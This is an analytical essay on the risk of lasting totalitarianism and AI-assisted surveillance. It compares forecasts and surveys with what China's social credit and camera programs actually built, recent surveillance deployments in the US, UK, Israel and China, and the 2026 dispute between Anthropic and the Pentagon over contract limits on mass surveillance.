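| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic tests of personality become cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use them | 3% |
| The same tests become available, and governments regulate them extensively | 10% |

World government changes Caplan's estimate by far the most, by a factor of 250. If the number of countries could only stay the same or fall to one, his overall figure of 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a world government. He expected countries to unite gradually over centuries, as Europe has begun to, perhaps because of exaggerated fears of disaster. He gave no separate estimate for better surveillance, which fits his view that it matters little. AI hardly features in his reasoning, and a later 80,000 Hours podcast introduced him as "pretty sceptical" that it would bring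 extreme, rapid change.

Clare puts the risk of stable totalitarianism at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. He thinks there is a significant chance that powerful AI will give someone the technical means to entrench their rule, but only a 5 per cent chance that someone who had those means and tried would succeed. The overall risk therefore can't exceed 5 per cent, and it is below 1 per cent if the chance that someone has the means and tries is less than one in five. He expects anyone trying to rule forever to face technical problems, fierce resistance and endless social change.

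Clare's estimate is closer to Caplan's than it looks, because it covers one century rather than ten. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent is about half a per cent per century, which is below Clare's limit of 1 per cent. If that limit applied to each of the next ten centuries, the total would be almost 10 per cent. The two disagree more about how lasting totalitarianism would come about. Caplan counts only a world government, while Clare also includes a regime that takes over one great power and stays in control of it. Clare thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

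Clare writes that the risk seems low partly because the outcome would be so awful that the rest of the world would make a big effort to stop it. That is reasonable for an open attempt at conquest, which other countries would have strong reasons to resist. It is less reassuring if a great power slowly became totalitarian at home, because other governments have often tolerated that.

An older profile, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, calls the risk "much lower" than 5 per cent, on the ground that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's threshold was only a thousand years. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) the profile quotes, uses a different test. He treats an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a catastrophe comparable to extinction because it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. It need not be impossible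 to escape or last for millions of years. A 300-year tyranny that left humanity likely to die out would count, while a 2,000-year tyranny from which civilization fully recovered would be a dark age.

One scenario Ord describes is an enforced dystopia, which a small group imposes on everyone else. He thinks automated monitoring of everything that happens in public could make such regimes far more stable than Hitler's or Stalin's. He also says the internet and encrypted messages give rebels new tools, and that the balance between regimes and rebels could shift either way. He concludes that enforced dystopia is a realistic possibility, and the evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular probability.

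### Surveys of concern

Many AI researchers worry about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent said this one deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same share said so about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and only false information and the manipulation of public opinion worried more of them.

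The 73 per cent figure measures the researchers' concern about AI control of populations, not how likely they thought it was. One researcher might choose "extreme" concern because of a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and another because censors already use AI every day. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the scenarios people find likely from those they find disastrous. The question also wasn't limited to permanent control, so it would cover a dictator who used AI for ten years and then fell.

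People express far more concern about each of eleven risks when a survey lets them worry about all of them than when it asks them to pick one. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a survey of 4,260 AI researchers that researchers at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The survey included an open question about what one thing worried people most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that malicious use, at 11 per cent, and misuse, at 10 per cent, were among the most prominent answers. Some of the people who gave those answers may have been thinking of governments.

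Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found none that would greatly change the results. About 10 per cent of the participants said they had thought extensively about AI's effects on society, so few seem to have been campaigners, but most were giving a fairly quick opinion on a political question, in which they had no special expertise.

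### Forecasts that someone could check

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), collected probability forecasts in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. It asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. The index currently classes two that way, China and Russia. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about two in 2040.

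The experts were gloomier about a world in which AI could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance of at least four authoritarian states in the top ten, which would require two of the eight democracies to fall. The chance of at least five was 5 per cent. Forecasters who expected higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

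Anyone will be able to check this forecast, because it has a date, a list of countries and a published index. For it to come true, a country such as the United States would have to fall a long way, since the index classes a country as authoritarian if it scores 4 or less out of 10, and the United States scored 7.85 in 2024. But the 25 per cent figure applies only if AI advances that fast, so slower progress would leave it untested. A country that turned authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI would also count, and a country that becomes authoritarian can later recover.

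Researchers can't yet check a forecast about the next thousand years, but they can test some of the claims behind it. If surveillance protects rulers from resistance, autocracies that adopt it should fall less often over the next twenty years than similar ones that don't. Researchers would have to control for wealth, since richer governments buy more cameras and are probably harder to overthrow even without them. Caplan's theory predicts that the advantage would be small and that successors would relax totalitarian rule about as often in closely monitored countries as elsewhere. It would gain support if a reformer like Gorbachev took power in one of the most closely monitored autocracies, while a run of hard-line successors in those countries would be evidence against it.

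## Predictions for 2020 about China, compared with what was built

China is the best test so far of predictions about total surveillance, because its government set public targets for 2020 and foreign observers published predictions of what would exist there by then. The targets were instructions to subordinates rather than forecasts, and those subordinates had good reason to report success whatever happened. Many foreign observers based their predictions on the targets, but left out the qualifications and assumed the government would succeed.

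### One score for every citizen

In June 2014, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*. The plan called for laws and standards by 2020, a credit investigation system covering all of society, and ways to reward people who keep trust and punish those who break it. It used "trust" broadly enough to cover unsafe mines, tainted food, tax evasion, misleading prices and officials who break promises, so much of the plan was about companies and the government itself. Nobody could measure some of the goals, such as a stronger "sense of sincerity in the entire society". For others, officials only had to "basically" complete the work, which made it easy to declare success.

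Foreign writers made more specific predictions. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), summarizing a Wired UK article, reported that the State Council would launch a system in 2020 to rate citizens' "trustworthiness". Liang (2018) wrote in the journal *Policy & Internet* that the government aimed to score trustworthiness by that year. In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". In *China's social credit score* (2022), Vincent Brussee describes the popular version, in which an algorithm uses cameras and internet records from across the country to calculate a number for each person that determines their place in society.

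Specialists objected before the deadline. Jamie Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, replied to Pence's speech in 2018 that no such system existed. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019) that neither the 2014 plan nor any other high-level legal document on social credit mentioned a score. That was slightly too strong. Brussee found that in late 2016 the State Council said it would "explore" a system of personal integrity scores, which gave the foreign prediction some basis, though exploring such a system falls far short of scoring 1.4 billion people.

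CHRGJ's *Technology & Human Rights* (2021), from a human rights center at New York University, notes that commentators often mistook voluntary commercial schemes for the government's program. The best known, Sesame Credit, gave its users a score, but it belonged to the Alibaba group, and China's central bank eventually refused the company a credit license.

### What social credit became

Daum divides the real system into three parts: ordinary financial credit reports, blacklists of people and companies that break laws or ignore court orders, and campaigns to teach honesty. The blacklists most resemble how foreigners picture the system. If a court orders a man to repay a loan and he refuses, the court can put his name on a public list. Other agencies have agreed to act on the list, so he may be unable to buy plane tickets or other expensive goods. Lao Duan, the debtor whose face appeared on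 a Beijing billboard, fits this description, and shaming him did not require a score.

Brussee, in *China’s social credit system is actually quite boring* (2021), puts the number of blacklisted citizens and companies at about 10 million, less than 1 per cent of the population. About three-quarters were blacklisted for ignoring court orders. The rest were mostly companies that had sold unsafe food, polluted or failed to pay their workers. Before the blacklists, a company punished in one province could move to another and start again.

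Daum argues that social credit hardly expanded what the government collects. It mainly brought existing records together under each person's or company's identification number and published some of them. Enforcement changed more, because several agencies could now punish the same offence.

Even the sharing of records worked poorly. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS, counted 47 institutions involved in shaping the system. Only 10 to 25 per cent of the records from various specialized blacklists reached the central social credit databases. One foreign company had a serious offence recorded on one government platform but not on another. MERICS called social credit the least digitized of China's technology-driven monitoring projects because it relied heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions.

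Local figures made the system look more advanced than it was. By mid-2020 its 28 model cities claimed to have collected 10 billion pieces of data, or more than 70 for each resident. Brussee found that one department in the city of Anqing supplied 90 per cent of the uploads there, while many departments in Hefei uploaded no more than a hundred items a week. Cities that gathered more data seemed to blacklist fewer people. Somebody evidently wrote one of Anqing's blacklist entries by hand, since it described in detail how a man cut through a fence at a Covid checkpoint with pliers and drove over a Communist Party flagpole, causing 20 yuan (about $3) of damage.

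Some cities did try scoring people. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and posting certain comments online. In Rongcheng, volunteers reported neighbors who quarreled or failed to clear snow. Official media criticized several of these schemes, partly because they restricted citizens' legal rights. In 2019 the central government said that cities could not use scores to penalize people. Wenzhou switched to a scheme that only gave rewards, and in 2021 Rongcheng did the same and made its scheme voluntary. Brussee compares the remaining schemes to an airline loyalty program that few people bother to use.

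Counts of these schemes differ because researchers count different things. MERICS lists 43 pilot cities, but they were testing social credit in general. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center, counts only city systems that collect data on behavior and combine rewards with punishments. It finds them in 19 of about 330 cities.

The system could still do harm without a universal score, because officials could misuse its blacklists. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who protested against compulsory teaching in Mandarin, and one city blacklisted a person whose online comments had supposedly caused panic about Covid.

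### Social credit in 2026

Six years after the 2020 deadline, China is still adding lists and refining the rules for getting off them. 赵 (2026), in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, reports new rules for a list of seriously untrustworthy people and companies in finance. In Beijing alone, 285,000 businesses completed "credit repair" in the first half of the year, according to 中新网's *上半年北京28.5万户经营主体完成信用修复* (2026). *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), explains that repair leaves the record in place and changes its status from "untrustworthy, not repaired" to "untrustworthy, repaired".

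Social credit confuses people in China too. In *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026), a column for the business news site Caixin, Liu Xinhai criticizes a well-known professor for treating four things as one: public credit records, bank credit reports, court blacklists and ratings on shopping platforms. Because China has no single national score, people have to work out which office to visit, and Liu warns that those who can't tell the four apart may go to the wrong one or pay swindlers who promise to clean up their records.

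Recent academic and political writers rarely claim outright that every citizen has a single score, but traces of the idea remain in their work. In June 2026 Sania and colleagues described social credit as a system that aggregates large amounts of data "for behavioral scoring", which fits a few city pilots much better than the national system. A month later Schneier and Penney wrote of social credit "systems" in the plural and gave a blacklisted debtor as their example, which is closer to the truth. They also wrote that China was integrating its camera systems with social credit nationwide, but the evidence of poor data sharing casts doubt on how far that has gone.

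### Full coverage by 2020

The government set more concrete targets for cameras. In May 2015 nine Party and government bodies called for video surveillance to cover 100 per cent of "key public areas" by 2020, with all cameras there networked. Cities already had a program called Skynet. For the countryside the government started "Sharp Eyes", named after a saying of Mao Zedong's that praised people who spied on one another. According to Chinascope, officials aimed for "full coverage, network sharing, real time availability, and full control" in rural areas by 2020.

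Sharp Eyes also let villagers take part in the monitoring through an application that showed surveillance video on their televisions or phones. *Sharp Eyes Surveillance Program Expands Dramatically*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes two researchers who saw the program as a mixture of advanced technology and Mao-era crowd-sourced monitoring.

Radio Free Asia's *China Aims For Near-Total Surveillance, Including in People's Homes*, from March 2018, went much further. It forecast that by 2020 China would have a complete national facial recognition network and near-total surveillance of city residents, even at home, through smart televisions and phones. It based this partly on a Chinese newspaper's account of the official targets, which replaced "key public areas" with 100 per cent coverage. Its figures for Sichuan were less alarming, with more than 40,000 Sharp Eyes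 cameras installed in more than 14,000 villages, or about three in each.

*State of Surveillance*, a 2020 study by ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, is the best evidence of what local governments were buying. It describes decades of overlapping projects that reached different places at different times. ChinaFile examined about 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020, and found that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. The number of contracts that mentioned facial recognition rose from 1 in 2009 to about 470 in 2019. Sharp Eyes contracts since 2016 came to more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion), or about $1.50 per person over more than four years, while Bostrom's Panopticon would cost $140 per person every year. China also spent on other surveillance programs.

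Officials placed the cameras unevenly. In Xiqiao, a town of 300,000 people in southern China, they planned ten facial recognition cameras along a tourist's way up the local mountain, the last beside a giant statue of a Buddhist goddess. But when Chongxin county in the northwest sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, only five were for facial recognition, three at the bus station and two at a temple.

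Connecting the cameras proved harder than buying them. ChinaFile found more than 8,500 agencies among the buyers in about 22,000 contracts for surveillance equipment. No database held all the country's surveillance data, and even a sophisticated tracking system could lose someone who crossed a county line. In 2019, Beijing was still trying to build a platform for departments to share video from 200,000 cameras. The city planned to keep most footage for 30 days, whereas Villasenor had forecast a permanent archive in 2011.

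Two counties in Gansu province asked for software that would give everyone on camera a daily score for suspicious behavior, such as entering an area for the first time. This is closer to the dystopian score that foreigners imagined than anything in the national social credit plan, but it was part of a camera project. A procurement notice also shows only what officials wanted, not whether the software was built.

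ChinaFile's study ended seven months before the deadline, so it can't settle whether China met its official target, which also depends on which places officials counted as "key". The prediction of near-total surveillance was clearly too high. During the pandemic, some people reported that officials had put cameras outside or even inside their apartments, but these cameras were part of quarantine, not of a network covering every home. The civil rights lawyer Xu Zhiyong, whom the police badly wanted, hid for nearly two months in the winter of 2019–20 by not using a mobile phone, although he sometimes went out to eat and exercise. The police eventually found him, and outsiders don't know whether facial recognition helped.

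### How many cameras China has

Published totals for surveillance cameras in China range from under 200 million to over 600 million. Some are estimates and others are forecasts, but writers often repeat forecasts as actual counts. The first four figures below come from the market research firm IHS Markit. The 2019 estimate is the firm's world total multiplied by China's share, which it put at a little over half.

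| Year | Cameras in China | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 176 million | IHS Markit estimate |
| 2019 | About 400 million | IHS Markit estimate |
| 2020 | 626 million | IHS Markit forecast, reported in 2017 |
| 2021 | Just over 500 million | IHS Markit forecast from 2019 |
| 2026 | Over 600 million | Schneier and Penney |

The number of cameras would have had to grow by 37 per cent a year to reach 626 million in four years. By 2019 the firm expected far fewer, even for 2021. The original forecast for 2020 was therefore probably too high, though there could plausibly be over 600 million by now.

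The large totals also include private cameras in places such as shops, offices and homes, and procurement records suggest that the state's own cameras are a small share. Xiqiao planned at least 1,400 cameras, about one for every 214 residents. At that rate, China would have fewer than 7 million. Shenzhen, one of the most heavily monitored cities, had installed 1.34 million by 2017, roughly one for every ten residents. Even at that density, China would have about 140 million. Both estimates are crude because local records may be incomplete, but they are far below 600 million.

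To estimate how many cameras are in use, market researchers generally work from sales and have to guess how long a camera lasts. With sales of 100 million a year in China, 500 million cameras would be in use if they lasted five years and 600 million if they lasted six.

For total surveillance, the important number is how many cameras the police can watch or search without visiting the owner. Several Chinese provinces sought platforms that would send video from hotels, schools, petrol stations and shops straight to the police, whereas American police mostly collect private footage after a crime. Patel's estimate for the United States leaves out the difficulty of accessing private cameras. If the Chinese platforms work, they remove much of that difficulty, but nobody has published a reliable count of the cameras connected to them.

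### The platform in Xinjiang

China came closest to the scenarios of total surveillance in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. A repressive campaign began there in late 2016, and by credible estimates the authorities held up to a million people in political education camps. The police relied heavily on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how this system worked, based on a copy of the mobile app that officials used with it, which a security company in Berlin reverse-engineered. The researchers couldn't log in, so they learned what instructions the app gave officials but saw little of the central system.

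The platform first collected data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and the gates of housing compounds and schools. It also tracked electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials visited homes and typed in much of the rest, including each person's height, blood type, religious practice and political affiliation. In a separate program, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

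The system identified people by linking these records to their national identity number. The app could also use facial recognition to check whether someone matched the photograph on an identity card.

The analysis of the data was much cruder than the equipment that collected it. Much of the platform seems to have used simple "if this, then that" rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, an official had to investigate. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who used too much electricity, had too many children, seldom used their front door or enthusiastically collected money for a mosque. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Sania and colleagues likewise conclude that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined detentions.

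Some of the rules made it suspicious to avoid tracking. People elsewhere can avoid it by leaving their phones at home, but in Xinjiang someone who stopped using a smartphone or whose phone went "off-grid" could expect a visit from the authorities.

The platform sent "investigative missions" to officials' phones. For example, if a woman had stayed abroad too long, the app showed an official where she had gone and what the system had recorded of her last movements. The official questioned her or her relatives, recorded her contacts abroad and, if she was present, searched her phone for forbidden software. The official then reported whether she seemed suspicious. The authorities also drew up lists of people for officials to consider for detention. Checkpoints received alerts about wanted people, and residents might be unable to leave their town, enter public places or go abroad, depending on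 how the system classified them.

This took a great deal of labor. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state companies and institutions to visit families regularly, and later made officials stay in people's homes. If all of them served at once, there was one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the police, compared with one Stasi employee or informant for every 59 East Germans. One Xinjiang official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red to keep up with the work the platform required. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and officials the authorities thought disloyal risked detention themselves.

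Human informants also supplied information that sensors could not. A camera may show that a man rarely uses his front door, but an official would probably have to ask his neighbors to learn that he doesn't socialize with them. In this respect, the system extended the Stasi's methods.

The surveillance system in Xinjiang also had gaps. Officials investigating someone who had gone off-grid could record on a form that the person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch points out that a system connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China should already have had this information. The system's official purpose was to counter terrorism, but most of the behavior it flagged had no clear connection to it. The government had little need for accuracy, since it was willing to detain hundreds of thousands of people.

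Residents overestimated the technology, and their fear made it more effective. One man told Human Rights Watch that police had stopped his car and plugged his phone into a machine for five minutes. He said people didn't know which content was illegal. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies the region, told ChinaFile that rumors "make people think it's better than it really is".

### Why the predictions went wrong

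The predictions were most exaggerated where observers treated separate projects as one system. Blacklists, commercial scores, city experiments and police cameras all existed, so each news story about one of them seemed to confirm that the single system existed too. But a debtor's place on a court blacklist did not depend on camera footage, and the points a city awarded for clearing snow did not affect a bank loan in another province.

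Predictions about equipment were more accurate than predictions about data integration. A county can order 400 cameras and count them when they arrive. To share data, agencies have to agree on formats, correct one another's mistakes and give up some control over their records, and officials gain little by doing so. Headquarters can demand 100 per cent of both cameras and data sharing, but it can check the cameras much more easily.

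Integration may take longer than predicted. Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ChinaFile that these projects would last years or decades and could be effective without being perfect. The Chinese government listed poor networking and sharing among its problems as early as 2015. Its agencies have since begun to use language models, which can handle untidy records better than older software. A failed prediction for 2020 is therefore weak evidence about 2030.

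The same predictions understated what happened in Xinjiang, since none described a region where software would help select people for mass detention. There was some public warning in March 2016, when the state-owned military contractor behind the platform announced that it had won a contract to collect information on citizens' everyday behavior and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. But someone who judged the danger by the quality of the software would still have underestimated it, because the government made up for the software's crude rules with checkpoints and visits from officials.

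Brussee argues that Beijing has no reason to build an all-encompassing score for everyone, because most people behave well and it can watch dissidents more efficiently with targeted tools. This argument fits most of China but not Xinjiang, where the authorities treated whole ethnic groups as suspects and so had a reason to watch everybody. ChinaFile found that Xinjiang used much of the same technology as other provinces. The biggest differences were whom the government targeted and how many checkpoints and police stations it was prepared to staff. A forecaster could not have predicted either from the price of cameras or the progress of AI.

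## What governments have deployed since 2025, compared with the recent scenarios

Recent scenarios of total surveillance share five elements: continuous capture of everyone, records linked across agencies, AI that interprets what people say and do, automatic enforcement, and the removal of human staff. By late 2026 governments were using some version of the first four on at least part of the population, but they had hardly begun to remove human staff. They mostly use the most intrusive systems on people with weak legal protection, such as immigrants in the United States, Palestinians in the occupied territories, and ethnic minorities and dissidents in China.

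### Faces and phones

In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, gave its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify. When an officer points the phone at someone's face, the app searches about 200 million government images and returns possible names and immigration records. According to internal documents obtained by the technology news site 404 Media, people may not decline a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago alleged that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. That is routine use, but officers have to choose and scan each person individually, while London's police cameras scan that many faces in about two weeks.

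Purchased location data covers far more people. In September 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE was buying access to Webloc, a tool that shows which phones were in a given area at a given time and lets an analyst track a phone to where it is kept overnight. The data comes from ordinary apps and advertising networks, and the seller claims to cover hundreds of millions of phones. Webloc is probably the closest any American agency has publicly come to tracking everyone's movements. It has large gaps, since a phone appears only if one of its apps sells its location, and location data doesn't show what the phone's owner said or did.

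Britain has gone further than most democracies in scanning faces on the street. In January 2026 the government announced that the number of police vans with live facial recognition would rise from 10 to 50, so that every force in England and Wales could use one. London's police use the vans routinely, while many other forces are only starting to. If all 50 vans worked five days a week and each scanned as many faces per shift as the cameras in Ilford did, they would scan about 240 million faces a year, or roughly four per resident. The actual number would be lower, because most places are quieter than Ilford. The police say they immediately delete the data of people who match nobody on the watchlist. Even at the higher rate, the vans would scan the average resident for a few seconds every three months, which is far less than the continuous monitoring of a freedom tag.

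Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, said the same month that when she was justice secretary, her ultimate vision had been to use AI to achieve what Bentham attempted with his panopticon. She was talking about convicted offenders, not the public. Most writers on surveillance use "panopticon" as a warning, and ministers in democracies rarely use it to describe a goal.

### Records from tax offices and hospitals

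In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to get rid of "information silos", meaning databases that other agencies cannot see. ICE then asked the tax service for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 in August. The Associated Press reported that ICE had also gained access to the personal data of 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

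The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, rebuilt an older database called SAVE. Officials used to look up one immigrant at a time to check eligibility for a benefit. SAVE can now check a state's entire voter list against Social Security records. By January 2026 it had checked 49.5 million registrations, and the department had referred about 10,000 (0.02 per cent) for investigation, according to The New York Times. Local officials in Texas and Missouri then found citizens among the people flagged as possible noncitizens, which is to be expected when registered noncitizens are so rare.

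Software from Palantir, a data analysis company, combines some of these records. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose whom to arrest and to track who has left the country. The contract shows only what ICE wanted. There is better evidence of use for another Palantir tool, ELITE, which 404 Media described in January 2026. It puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each, and scores how likely the person is to still live at the address. Some of the addresses come from the health department.

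Each of these links connects two agencies, and most serve immigration enforcement. Nobody has shown that the federal government keeps a single file on every resident that combines tax, health and travel records with messages. But changing the purpose of a link is easier than building one, and SAVE has already gone from checking immigrants to checking voters.

### Machines that read

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a database that a researcher had found unprotected on a Chinese server. It held 133,000 pieces of online text and instructions for a language model to flag sensitive content about politics, social life or the military. High-priority topics included pollution, labor disputes, political satire and complaints about corrupt police. This is good evidence that somebody in China had replaced keyword lists with software that can detect implied meaning, as Schneier expected.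 The database doesn't show how well the software worked, and nobody has established which organization built it.

In *The party's AI* (December 2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, found that AI was in use or under development at every stage of Chinese criminal justice, including street cameras, police work, courts and prisons. Some courts use it to draft documents and recommend sentences. The institute also described work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which could let the state monitor conversations that software built for Mandarin handles badly. Large Chinese technology companies use AI to censor their own platforms and sell the tools to smaller firms, but they still employ people to review cases the software can't resolve. Much of the evidence comes from official plans and company advertising,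 so it is better evidence of what is intended than of how well the systems work.

OpenAI's reports on misuse of its products describe individual users. In February 2025 the company banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to correct the code of a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations abroad and pass the results to the Chinese authorities (Hussain 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*). In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built it. ChatGPT is not officially available in China, so these reports reveal only the officials and contractors who were careless enough to use an American product.

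Israel has the best-documented archive of a whole population's telephone calls. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the army's eavesdropping unit, had been storing recordings of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's servers since 2022. The unit's data there had grown to 11,500 terabytes, or about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it was telephone calls, that is about 36 hours for each of the 5.5 million inhabitants, or five weeks of calls at the hour a day Villasenor assumed. Transcribing all of it with software would cost $10 million at the 5 cents an hour used earlier. A few months before, The Guardian had reported that the unit was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that officers could ask it questions about people. This is very close to Schneier's scenario of mass spying,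 although the reporting does not establish that AI reviews every call.

American examples of AI reading are more limited. Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, lists a Palantir tool that uses language models to summarize and translate tips from the public to ICE. The people who send tips want the government to read them. A State Department plan that Axios reported in March 2025 was more intrusive. The department planned to have AI review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and to revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The posts were public, but many of the students would not have expected an official to read them.

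### Officers, contractors and automatic penalties

Penalties are closest to automatic online, where a Chinese platform can delete a post or suspend an account within seconds. Almost every documented offline system relies on a person to decide or act at the last step, as Queensland's traffic cameras do.

In the best-documented cases, AI has not yet reduced the number of people doing this work. In January 2026 Homeland Security said that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in about a year. The magazine Wired had earlier found plans for ICE to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media, some of them around the clock. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese campaign to harass and discredit dissidents, which a user linked to the police had documented in ChatGPT. The campaign seemed to involve hundreds of operators running thousands of fake accounts.

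Easier identification can increase the demand for staff. An app that produces 50 likely addresses is of little use to an agency with two officers free that day, so the agency has a reason to ask for more. Tokson, and Davidson and colleagues, expect demand to fall in the long run, once robots or automatic penalties can replace the officers too.

The table summarizes the nearest case for each element.

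| Element of the scenarios | Nearest documented case | Scale | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous capture of everyone | Phone locations bought by ICE | Hundreds of millions of phones | 404 Media | Many phones, and all sound and pictures |
| Records joined across agencies | SAVE checks of American voters | 49.5 million registrations | The New York Times | One file per person, and reliable matching |
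| AI interpretation of content | Archive of Palestinian calls | About 200 million hours of audio | The Guardian | Proof that AI reviews every call |
| Automatic enforcement | Deletion of posts in China | Major platforms, no reliable total | Australian Strategic Policy Institute | Automatic penalties offline |
| Removal of human staff | AI censorship in China | No reliable total | Australian Strategic Policy Institute | Fewer police, and no human reviewers |

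### Anthropic's two restrictions

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on documents The Intercept obtained by suing the government, reports that the contracts were for prototypes that later became the basis of AI tools on the military's classified networks. American defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024.

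Most public information about the dispute that followed comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the military did with Claude.

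In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Starting in December, Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, emailed each other draft contract language. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

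Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain label lets the government exclude a supplier for fear of sabotage or spying. Lin later noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger to national security.

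Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal notice followed on 4 March.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes". Its original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal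 authorities, so it was unclear whether the clause prohibited anything the law allowed.

On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language to their contract. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking people with data bought from companies. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. As further safeguards, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, where it operates its own filters, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

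These limits are better than Anthropic's in one respect, since OpenAI says it can check whether the Pentagon respects them, although outsiders can't. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's original claim about mass surveillance "misleading at best".

The wording leaves gaps even if everyone follows it. The word "intentionally" leaves room for data about Americans that an agency gathers while watching foreigners. In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" means mainly citizens and permanent residents, so the term excludes most of the people ICE looks for. The agreement binds the Pentagon but not Homeland Security.

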